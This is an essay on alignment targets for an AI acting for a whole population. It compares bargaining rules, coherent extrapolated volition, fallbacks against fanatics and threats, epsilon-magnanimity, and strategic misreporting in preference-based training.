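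Being indifferent to something is also different from agreeing to give it away. If Ruth owned 0.1% of the stock, she could decide who should have the part she doesn't need, and she might prefer happy beings to shrines. The 990 hold a surplus of 98.9%, so their mild opinions about its use could settle the outcome if they were asked. Sharing it equally among the ten is reasonable only if the 990 really have no opinion.

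It also matters what the ten want. Forethought guesses that if one in N people has altruistic preferences, then about ten in N people with roughly linear preferences do. So if 1% of the population were altruists, only one of the ten would be. The other nine might want shrines, or as many copies of themselves as possible. This isn't an objection to the arrangement if shrines are harmless and the resources would otherwise go to waste. But people who like the arrangement because they think the surplus would go to good causes should expect most of it to go elsewhere.

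Finally, people who are satisfied today may want more later, and a division of the universe may be hard to undo. To guard against this, the AI could reserve ten times what each of the 990 now wants. That would take about 1% of the resources and lower the share of each of the ten from 9.99% to 9.90%. Reserving a hundred times what the 990 now want would take about 10% and leave each of the ten with 9.0%. The ten would hardly notice the first reserve and could reasonably accept the second. But even the larger reserve would leave the ten with 90% of the resources, so it would protect Ruth much better against a change in her own wants than against Viktor.

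## Wants about other people's lives

A division that gives Ruth a house and Viktor a tenth of the universe satisfies them both only because neither cares what the other does with their share. Suppose a third person, Ines, wants a good home and also wants Ruth's family to live by the rules of Ines's religion. A larger share won't satisfy that second want, and neither will moving Ruth's family to another galaxy, because Ines wants them to obey the rules whether or not Ines ever hears about it. The AI can divide resources between Ines and Ruth, but Ruth's family either obeys or doesn't, so the AI can't give the two women different outcomes.

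Many wants about other people are welcome. If Ines wanted Ruth's children to be healthy, Ruth would be glad. Even the want about religion is limited, since Ruth's obedience would fully satisfy it, and Ines might give it up in return for something else. The hardest case is someone who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. No amount of suffering would fully satisfy this want, whereas a positional want is satisfied once the person is ahead of everyone. More resources usually make compromise easier, but here they make it harder, because an AI with more resources could cause more suffering.

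### A randomly chosen dictator

Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to let a few people with a strong preference outweigh many with a weak one. One version does this with Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he proposed for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for the theories bargain in an imaginary parliament over what she should do. In the version for a whole population, the delegates represent people and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with an option that gets 1% of the votes having a 1% chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but bargaining this way gives a majority some reason to make concessions to minorities.

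If nobody makes a deal, each delegate votes for whatever their own person likes best, so the fallback is a dictator picked at random from the population. This is reasonable enough for people who only want resources for themselves. If there are a thousand such people and their utility is linear in resources, each of them values a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning everything as much as a 0.1% share.

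Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes what happens if a few people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics. The fanatics sincerely want the AI to punish heretics as severely as it can, but they prefer the certainty of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. Their delegates offer to vote for the lesser punishment if the heretics' delegates do too. The heretics' delegates have to act as if refusing would carry a real risk of the worst punishment, so they accept if that punishment is terrible enough. The AI then hurts nearly everyone, although nearly everyone wanted it not to. The heretics' delegates could have ignored the fanatics if they had been free to bargain based on how the votes would really be settled.

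Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023, and gave some numbers. Suppose 1% of people would create an outcome 100 times as bad for the others as a good outcome is good. If a good outcome is worth 1 to the others, an empty future is worth 0, and any other dictator would give them the good outcome, the fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than an empty future, so the others would give up almost everything in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

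### Why a floor matters as much as a ceiling

If the worst outcome is only 10 times as bad as a good one is good, the fallback is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The others would then refuse any deal that cost them more than 11% of the value of a good outcome. In general, if a fraction p of people would cause a loss of L, the fallback is worth (1 − p) − pL to everyone else:

| Share of people who want to hurt the rest | Worst loss is 10 | Worst loss is 100 | Worst loss is 10,000 |
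|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | −0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

A low ceiling on her gains makes Ruth easy to accommodate, but it also makes her easy to frighten. Her gains stop at a thousand units, whereas an AI with a galaxy's resources could keep finding worse things to do to her family. Viktor cares only about monuments, so his worst outcome is having none, and threatening to torture him would achieve nothing. A floor on losses matters as much as a ceiling on gains, because without one, even a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome can outweigh everything Ruth stands to gain.

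How much the fanatics can extract also depends on whether they will settle for less. Suppose they are 1% of the population, each unit of harm lowers everyone else's utility by 1, and the worst possible harm is 10,000 units. If the fanatics want only harm and value it linearly, they will insist on at least 100 units for certain, because a 1% chance of 10,000 is worth that much to them. The others will accept at most 100, because a 1% chance of 10,000 is equally bad for them. No deal makes both sides better off, and the majority wins the actual vote.

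But suppose the fanatics' utility from h units of harm is h/(h + 100), which levels off as h grows. They would then accept any certain harm above 1 unit. The Nash solution for the whole population sets the harm at about 2 units, which leaves the others with a utility of about −1, worse than an empty future. If the worst possible harm is 100 million units, the solution sets the harm at about 960. So the fanatics who do best in this bargain would impose something dreadful if they could but are fairly content with much less. Fanatics who also want resources can trade too, as in Yudkowsky's example.

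### Bounds, rarity and other fallbacks

The argument from the St Petersburg game rules out utility functions with bottomless losses as well as those with limitless gains, but it doesn't determine where the floor is. With a floor at −10,000 and one fanatic in a hundred, the others still do far worse than in an empty future. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help either, because they would still accept the same gambles. Evolved animals perhaps lack joys as intense as their worst pains. Minds designed for happiness might have them, but the delegates have to bargain for people who are already alive.

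Such fanatics may be too rare to matter. The table supports this if losses have a floor, since one fanatic in a million has little leverage even when the worst loss is 10,000. Cederborg thinks the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell is common, but many people who say this may not mean it, or might change their minds if they knew more. A fanatic, though, may simply feel that any AI that leaves heretics unpunished is wicked, and she may not be making a factual mistake that extrapolation could correct. Extrapolation could still replace her morality with a gentler one, but she would be horrified by the replacement, so it isn't clear that the AI would still be acting for her.

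A better fallback seems more promising, but the obvious candidates also have problems. If delegates stop pretending that a lottery will settle the vote, a majority no longer needs to offer anyone else anything. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49%. Any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would let them, however little they care. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter them, but they would face no such risk if a powerful AI carried out their wishes.

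Another possible rule allows only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without AI. This protects the heretics, but Cederborg argues that in a group of billions, no option would pass. A tolerant AI is ruled out if even one person thinks a world run by it is worse than a world without AI, and an AI that punishes heretics is ruled out if even one heretic objects to the punishment.

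This doesn't apply to milder spite. Suppose an AI can hand out twenty cakes to nine heretics and a fanatic. The fanatic's utility rises by 1 for each cake he gets and falls by 1 for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 2 and each of them gains 1. Deals like this exist as long as everybody will accept some compensation. But to avoid being worse off, the fanatic must get at least as many cakes as the nine heretics put together, so he still benefits from his spite. And if even one person would accept no compensation, that person can veto everything the AI might do.

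### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own answer is to change which preferences count before the bargaining starts. He considers an ordinary man called Steve, whose single vote among billions gives him practically no influence over the AI's goals for him. A capable AI that aimed to hurt Steve would find a way. Cederborg would therefore count a preference about Steve only if it is a form of concern for his well-being, or if Steve approves of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would apply to everyone. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer vote for punishing heretics, so the heretics would have no reason to make concessions.

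Under such a rule, the AI will sometimes refuse to do what the group wants. In an example from *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a man called Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, the change has no side effects, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but one that gives him a say over preferences about himself would not. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both, and that people should insist on having a say.

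His example shows that the two can conflict, but it is less clear how to write the rule. Someone who sincerely believes that harsh punishment will save Steve's soul is concerned for his well-being, so the wording could allow the preference it should exclude. Some harmful preferences also don't mention their victims. A person could hurt Steve by having the AI create new people whom Steve cares about and then mistreat them, as the AI does in Cederborg's description of the lesser punishment. Taken literally, the rule would also ignore a wish to imprison a murderer who doesn't want to go to prison, though the AI could still restrain him because people want to protect others from him.

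Cederborg presents the rule as one of many possible versions, and considers a say over preferences about oneself necessary but not sufficient for safety. It would at least rule out the random dictator, as well as variance scaling, which can let a person with a single desired outcome outvote billions.

### A bargain in two stages

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to keep people from controlling one another's lives without judging each preference separately. In her proposal, people bargain, and if they fail to agree, everyone dies, which is what she expects to happen if nobody builds an aligned AI. This guarantees each person something better than death, but perhaps only a little better for someone whom many others want to control.

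Suppose Ruth's utility is 10 if she lives as she likes, 4 if she lives by Ines's rules, and 0 if she dies. Ines will have a good life in any case, and her utility is 6 if Ruth lives as she likes and 10 if Ruth obeys. If the two bargain once, the Nash solution is a lottery with an 11/12 chance that Ruth lives as she likes. If there are four people like Ines, the Nash solution is that Ruth obeys for certain. Kosoy's example of the danger is a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and would prefer it not to happen anywhere.

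She therefore starts with a bargain in which each person's utility function behaves as if everyone else's experiences were already just as that person wishes. Let xᵢ be person i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ everyone else's, and y whatever matters to people but nobody experiences directly. The AI replaces i's utility function u with

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the largest value of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the others.

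Kosoy calls this "denosing". Each Ines now gets a utility of 10 whether Ruth obeys or not, so none of them gains anything by making her obey, and Ruth lives as she likes. The fanatics lose their leverage in the same way, because the AI treats their wish for heretics to suffer as already granted.

The AI then scores this outcome with everyone's original utility function, which gives 10 for Ruth and 6 for each Ines. These scores become the fallback for another bargain, which uses the original functions. The Ineses can still ask Ruth to change, but they have to offer her something worth more than the 6 she would lose. People can also trade at this stage. If Alice and Bob each have something in their private world that appals the other but matters little to its owner, they can agree to give those things up.

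The proposal depends on separating one person's experiences from another's, which may not always be possible. Suppose Ines wants to experience Ruth's suffering in every detail, through a perfect simulation of Ruth. If the AI counts the simulated suffering as Ines's experience, she may get it in the opening bargain, and Ruth's fallback then includes it. If the AI counts the simulation as Ruth, Ines may have to live through Ruth's greatest pleasures instead. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more rigorous version could disregard any wish to run other people's minds, but the theory she would base it on had unsolved problems. Critics doubted that it could catch every indirect way of referring to someone.

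The bargain also includes only people who are alive when the AI starts. Nobody could simulate an existing person without consent, but someone could create a crowd of new people to dominate. Kosoy conceded that this could be bad but still preferred it to extinction. The new people would have to rely on existing people who cared enough to bargain for them.

People can also gain by lying. If Ines claims that an outcome she could tolerate is worse than death, the bargain can't select it, and she may get something better. If enough people do this, every outcome will be one that someone claims is worse than death, and only the fallback will be left. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer, so that skill at bargaining wouldn't matter, but the lawyers would have the same reason to exaggerate.

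Some people might sincerely prefer universal death to nearly anything else, for example because they think life isn't worth any suffering. Denosing helps with this, since it treats their wishes about other parties' experiences as satisfied. For those who still can't agree, Kosoy considered a stronger version that also ignores their preferences about y. The AI can't do this to everyone, because nobody's preferences would then determine y. Somebody would have to choose whose preferences about y to ignore, and those people might include altruists who worry about extreme suffering.

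### Threats

Unlike fanatics, who want the harm itself, someone who makes a threat can be indifferent to the harm. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay, Bob cares how people treat animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

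In bargaining terms, Alice has chosen a fallback that is terrible for Bob. Cederborg's rule wouldn't stop her, because she doesn't need any preference about Bob to do this, and the animals aren't parties to the bargain. Giving Bob his own galaxy wouldn't help him either, because she could still mistreat the animals in hers.

If people carry out even a few such threats, the damage depends greatly on how a moral view combines good and bad. Suppose a civilisation fills a hundred billion solar systems with flourishing, except for one in a million, which it fills with equally intense misery because of threats. Let R be the number of solar systems, and suppose that views with a ceiling use the curve R/(R + 1), so that one flourishing system reaches half the ceiling.

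| How the view counts good and bad | Value of this future, if the best is 1 |
|---|---|
| Linear, subtracting bad from good | 0.999998 |
| Subtracts bad from good, then applies the ceiling | Almost exactly 1 |
| Counts them separately, with a ceiling on good and an equal floor on bad | 0.00001 |
| Counts them separately, with a ceiling on good and no floor on bad | −99,999 |

Views that count harms separately lose the most, because the value of good things reaches its ceiling early and adding more can't make up for the misery. The bottom row assumes that each solar system of misery subtracts 1, so a hundred thousand of them outweigh everything good in the galaxy many times over. The top two rows assume that misery and flourishing have equal weight. If misery counted a million times as much, both results would be negative.

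A person with one of the bottom two views is harder to satisfy than she may seem. A few thousand solar systems would give her nearly all the good she could want, but she also needs everyone else to refrain from causing misery in all the others. Her small share doesn't secure that, and anyone who can threaten to cause misery can demand the share back.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The two haven't studied the problem in depth, and say there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They think preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, but they aren't sure that a legal system that reliably did so would last, or that everyone would agree to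 it. Alice would have a reason to refuse, because she would lose her best source of income.

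## Choosing an alignment target for a mixed population

The designer of an AI that acts for a whole population has to choose its goal before knowing how many people resemble Ruth and how many resemble Viktor. Some goals work reasonably well whatever the mix, but others turn out very badly if the designer guesses wrong.

### Epsilon-magnanimity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle that a designer could follow without knowing the proportions. They call it epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It applies to resource-satiable values that have a little support and no direct opposition, and that lose out to more popular values only because resources are limited. When a minute fraction of all resources is enough to satisfy such a value, it should get that fraction. Besides basic incomes, this could cover community projects, aesthetic ideals and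 help for wild animals.

The main example is an economy in which 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year and futuristic healthcare. A similar policy today would take a larger share of output, pay people less, and perhaps lead many of them to stop working. The case for it is therefore stronger in the richer economy. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, the six doublings needed to reach the richer economy would take about 210 years, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that output could double every year or even every month once machines match human minds.

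When a tiny fraction of resources is enough to satisfy a preference, it matters most that the fraction isn't zero. Suppose a very rich state could give everybody in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output. If it gives 0.1% for certain, nobody is poor. If it gives either 10% or nothing, depending on a coin toss, it gives fifty times as much on average but has an even chance of leaving everyone else in poverty. Similarly, a planner who cares mainly about people who like cheap meat, and only slightly about animals, allows factory farming while her country is poor but discourages it once the country is rich enough. This holds however slight her concern for animals is, as long as she has some.

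Bostrom and his co-authors give three reasons for the principle. First, many people alive now would prefer a future that followed it, especially those who lack the resources to meet their modest wants. Second, anyone unsure which values are right can adopt it as a precaution while giving up little, and a "moral parliament" of the kind described earlier might well vote for it. Third, people who want to be generous, or at least not to be "a complete jerk", have a reason to make sure the principle is followed.

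The argument from uncertainty depends on how one handles that uncertainty. Delegates in a parliament would probably give up 1% to win the votes of Ana's delegates. But adding up expected value across moral views could still take Ana's 1% away, just as adding up utilities did when Ben's weight was above 100. The first ground seems to me a stronger guide to a population's goal, because it appeals directly to what people want.

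In the population of a thousand, epsilon-magnanimity requires the AI to spend 0.099% of the stock on the 990 satiable people. It doesn't determine who gets the other 99.9%, and it does little for the ten linear people, because no tiny fraction would satisfy them. It also doesn't specify how many values qualify. If each received 0.1% of all resources, a thousand of them would use up everything.

The condition about opposition is hard to apply. Bostrom and his co-authors ask for "no direct opposition" in one place and "little objection" apart from cost in another. In a population of billions, almost every value has at least one sincere opponent, so the strict version would protect almost nothing. The looser version requires the designer to choose how much objection to allow.

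### When to measure what people want

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues point out in *Moral Change or Noise?* that alignment methods treat people's moral preferences as fixed, although these preferences often change. A designer who thinks people's wants will stay satiable can measure them today and act on the result, but has a reason to wait if they expect linear wants to appear as people get richer or reflect.

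Either mistake can be serious. Suppose the stock is 10²⁰ units, and each of the 990 has a faint linear want that she hasn't noticed, worth 1/10¹² per unit on a scale where fully satisfying her ordinary wants is worth 1. A designer who relies on preferences measured today gives each of the 990 a thousand units and divides the rest among the ten. An equal share would have been 10¹⁷ units, worth about 100,000 times as much to each of the 990 as what she got. Now suppose the 990 really are satiable, but the designer expects their preferences to become linear and gives everyone an equal share. Each of the ten then gets 0.1% of the stock instead of almost 10%, and almost all of the remaining 99% goes unused.

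The second mistake is much easier to correct, because the AI can hand out idle resources later but can't recover stars that Viktor has already turned into monuments. The designer could therefore build Ruth's house now and delay dividing the surplus. The ten would lose something by waiting, though Bostrom and his co-authors note that very long delays may not matter much to patient people.

Forethought gives another reason not to rely on today's answers. People with very different values agree about health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, that agreement may end. For example, someone who wants the most blissful life possible and someone who wants as many of her preferences satisfied as possible would both start by curing diseases. But the most blissful life may eventually contain hardly any preferences.

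Social pressure can also make people seem to agree. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If people get rich enough not to depend on their neighbours' approval, some may express wants they now keep quiet about, or develop new ones. A survey taken before then would probably make the population look easier to satisfy than it will be.

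### Choosing a rule without knowing the population

A designer who tested bargaining rules only on uniform populations would miss the main difference between the rules. In the table, everyone gets nothing if bargaining fails, a millionth of the stock is enough to satiate each satiable person, and each linear person has a different aim.

| Population | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum on a scale from 0 to 1 |
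|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 satiable people | Everyone fully satisfied | Everyone fully satisfied | Everyone fully satisfied |
| 990 satiable, ten linear | The 990 fully satisfied, the ten at 9.99% | Everyone at about 10% | The 990 fully satisfied, any division among the ten |
| 1,000 linear people | Everyone at 0.1% | Everyone at 0.1% | Any division |

Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agree in the top and bottom rows. In the middle row, if the designer chooses Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash, each of the 990 loses nine tenths of what she wants, and the share of each of the ten rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A designer who is unsure which row applies therefore risks little by choosing Nash, at least if the satiable people have definite satiation points. The rule still needs a fallback that doesn't expose them to terrible losses, since a small share of the resources doesn't protect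 them against a threat.

Dividing resources into separate shares can leave people worse off if their preferences are linear in resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who can spend their resources either on simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or on a good that everyone values. Each person values a unit of the shared good a thousand times less than a unit spent on her own simulations. But if a million people pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as she could have produced alone, so by her own standard she ends up a thousand times better off than if she had spent her share on simulations.

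The gain from pooling depends on how many people take part. A thousand people would only break even, and the ten linear people in the mixed population would each lose 99% of their gains. Pooling makes no difference to Ruth once she has her house. A designer who expects a large population of linear people should therefore let the bargain cover shared projects from the start, rather than hand out parcels and hope that a million owners organise the pooling themselves.

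### Limiting anyone's influence

If everyone is satiable, a cap on how much one person may own is harmless and mostly pointless. In the mixed population, limiting each of the ten to 1% of the stock would take away nine tenths of their gains and leave almost 90% of the stock unowned. The 990 would get no more of what they want, although they might be safer if nobody controlled a tenth of the universe.

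Power over other people may be easier to limit than ownership. Bostrom and his co-authors think that most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. If so, most people's desire for power levels off quickly, and guaranteeing them control over their own lives would satisfy much of it. Such a guarantee could limit what Viktor may do to Ruth without limiting how many monuments he builds.

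A cap on votes matters if people can copy themselves. Suppose Viktor makes 90 digital copies, who all want the same monuments, and each copy counts as a person in the Nash bargain. The monuments then get 91% of the surplus, and the other nine linear people get 1% each. The 990 would still have their houses, but with about a million copies even the houses would begin to shrink. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single copy would be enough to win the whole surplus, because two people would gain from each monument and only one from each shrine. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, copying wouldn't help Viktor, since every copy would get the same fraction from the same monuments.

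Bostrom and his co-authors describe the same problem for democracies. A society could deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One version of the first option splits a single vote among a person and her copies. The same split in the Nash bargain would return Viktor to a tenth of the surplus. A rule that makes a group's influence proportional to its share of the population, such as the one *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes, would need a similar adjustment if copies could join the group.

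### False reports

So far, we have assumed that the AI knows what everybody wants. If the AI has to rely on what people report, satiable people have no reason to exaggerate under the Nash solution but a strong reason to do so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Suppose one of the 990 claims to be linear. Under Nash, the AI gives her 9.08% of the stock, but she is no more satisfied than before. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the claim raises her share from a ten-millionth of the stock to 9.09%, and she goes from getting a tenth of what she wants to getting all of it. A smaller lie would also satisfy her fully, since she only has to claim that she needs slightly more than ten times what she really does. If all 990 tell this smaller lie, each of them is fully satisfied and each of the ten gets 9.99%, which is what Nash would have given them if everyone had been honest.

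Ruth gains nothing by lying, but she loses nothing either, so she might claim to be linear just to have something in reserve. If all 990 satiable people did so, the share of each of the ten linear people would drop to 0.1%. A designer could discourage this by giving everyone who claims to be linear a 1% chance of getting nothing. Viktor would accept the risk, because he would still have a 99% chance of getting nearly a tenth of the universe. Ruth would be risking her house for resources that are worth nothing to her, so she would do better to report her wants honestly.

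People with logarithmic utility gain by lying under Nash. In the earlier example where the 990 start from a trillionth of the stock, each gets 74% of her largest possible gain if everyone is honest. If one of them claims to have linear utility, she gets 85%. If all 990 do, each gets 75%, barely more than if everyone is honest, but the share of each of the ten falls from 1.7% to 0.1%.

Strategic answers are a problem for existing training methods too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single labeller can almost completely spoil the result of one method designed for people with diverse preferences. In the paper's example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

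They also show that preventing such lies altogether can greatly reduce total utility. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must essentially either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. But this rule gave the fanatics their leverage when it was the fallback for bargaining.

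Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of the labellers' estimated preferences, which one extreme report can hardly move. Under further assumptions, this method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best total as the numbers of labellers and ratings grow. It would suit a population whose members mostly care about the same things. In the population of a thousand, though, the median person doesn't care about Viktor's monuments or Ruth's house, so an AI that followed the median would build neither.

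### Which compromises people prefer

A population might also have views about the rule itself. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the option with the largest sum or the one with the largest Nash product. They asked American adults to imagine a local health department choosing among three proposals that affected three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, lengthened lives, or lowered the cost of a medical visit. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

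In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while the second saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts whose areas represented the sums, three-dimensional charts whose volumes represented the products, or both. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed.

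With the numbers alone, 54% of answers favoured the Nash option and 17% favoured the option with the larger sum. With charts, 67% to 76% favoured the Nash option and 11% to 18% favoured the larger-sum option. Even the chart designed to represent sums increased support for the Nash option. The Nash option also did better than options chosen by maximin or by a sum with a penalty for inequality.

The answers without charts are rather noisy. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people chose it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it 64% to 76% of the time. The charts seem to have helped people understand the problem, so the results with charts are probably the better evidence.

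A preference for the Nash option may not mean that people reject adding utilities. Moore and colleagues note that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Someone who thinks the hundredth dollar is worth less to a group than the first can therefore add utilities and still choose the equal proposal. The equal proposal also has the higher total if each group's utility is the square root of its savings, at 21.4 against 21.1 for the unequal one.

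None of this shows whether people would prefer Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky, a choice that matters far more to Ruth. In a better test, participants would consider a group that gains nothing beyond a small amount, and judge whether it should give up most of that amount so that everyone gets an equal fraction of what they want. *Perceptions of Compromise*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, also covers sums and agreement-based rules, but a replication outside the United States by other researchers would be more informative.

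### What training data can reveal

Developers can't get the answer from the data they already collect, because the responses that raters compare rarely differ in the amount of resources at stake. Even if they did, the usual comparisons would show which option people prefer but reveal very little about how strongly they prefer it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why ratings can miss large differences in how strongly people prefer an answer. In the standard model of ratings, a person is more likely to choose the better of two options when the gap in utility is larger. She chooses it 99.995% of the time with a gap of 10, and practically always with a gap of 1,000. So if half the raters prefer one answer by 10 and the other half prefer another by 1,000, the votes split almost exactly evenly, even though the second answer has a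 much higher total utility.

Researchers usually limit this problem by assuming everyone's utility has a ceiling. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume utility lies between 0 and 1. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method achieves. Suppose people choose an answer worth 1 to them over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5, so average utility may be only 40% of the best achievable.

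That result depends heavily on the ceiling. If utilities could run up to 100, with people just as sensitive to a gap of 1 as before, the same formula would give a distortion of 250. With no ceiling, there is no guarantee. The theorem therefore applies only to populations in which nobody's utility is like Viktor's, unless someone has already rescaled it.

Gölz and his co-authors find that one method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It trains a system to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival system. It shares only a name with the Nash bargaining solution. The usual method can produce far more distortion, especially when developers keep the trained system close to the original one. A 2026 paper by Haghtalab and other colleagues, listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026),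 is more favorable to the usual method, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title.

Asking each person more than one question would help. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Their values have the same sum across people, but the first answer has the larger product. A single comparison per person can't reveal that difference, because raters split evenly whether they are all indifferent or strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

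The questions would have to vary the amounts to detect satiation. Ruth and Viktor both prefer a thousand units to five hundred, but Ruth would choose a thousand units for certain over a 60% chance of three thousand, while Viktor would take the gamble. Repeating the question with much larger amounts might reveal a weak linear preference, though people would be answering about wealth that nobody has experienced.

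The raters may also be contractors who don't represent the population, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which scores answers by a limited set of features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. A value with some support and no opposition, which epsilon-magnanimity is meant to protect, could therefore lose out because the model's features are too limited.

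### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against using aggregate preferences as an alignment target. They say that no developer with a realistic chance of building a very powerful AI has an incentive to make it impartially benevolent, because developers need investors and must obey their own governments. They also say that a single system that planned for everyone would need enormous amounts of information and would concentrate power dangerously. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated.

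They give the example of an AI that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, so adding up their answers would favour allowing it. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, makes a similar point about hospitals. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and doctors on diagnosis and treatment, although both follow principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Combining their preferences could hide these differences.

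For systems like these, the approach largely avoids the problem of satiability. An assistant that helps Ruth with her taxes should be honest and competent, and shouldn't help her defraud anyone. These requirements don't depend on whether she would be content with a thousand units. People can also agree much more easily on a few rules of conduct than on a scale for comparing everyone's utilities.

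Dividing a very large stock is different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agreement may count as fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position, or if nobody could reasonably reject it. The first test requires someone to choose the starting position, which raises the fallback problem again. The second test rules out some divisions. The 990 could reasonably reject one that left them with a tenth of what they want so that the ten could gain a negligible amount. Viktor could hardly object to giving up 0.1% so that everyone else could have a house. But he and the other nine would still have to agree on how to divide the remaining 99.9%, where any gain for one of them is a loss for another.

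Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that when people can't agree, letting each party run its own AI often loses little, as long as it doesn't affect others much. That works for Ruth, whose AI would leave almost everything untouched, but not for the ten, because any star one of their AIs uses is unavailable to the others. Another suggestion is to follow standards that people would agree on if they negotiated. To predict those standards, a designer would need to know what Ruth and Viktor would accept, and therefore whether their wants can be fully satisfied.

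For the division of resources, the approach mostly replaces the problem of choosing a scale with that of choosing a starting position. In a forum post, tylermjohn asks for a technical "bargain solver" to tackle this by working out how an AI can give the members of a group as much as possible of what they want. One advantage of negotiated standards is that people can see and contest them. But Li warns that participatory methods may work better for groups that already have the means to take part, and could make existing inequalities worse. The ten would also have far more reason than the 990 to negotiate over the surplus, since each of the ten could gain or lose a tenth of the universe.
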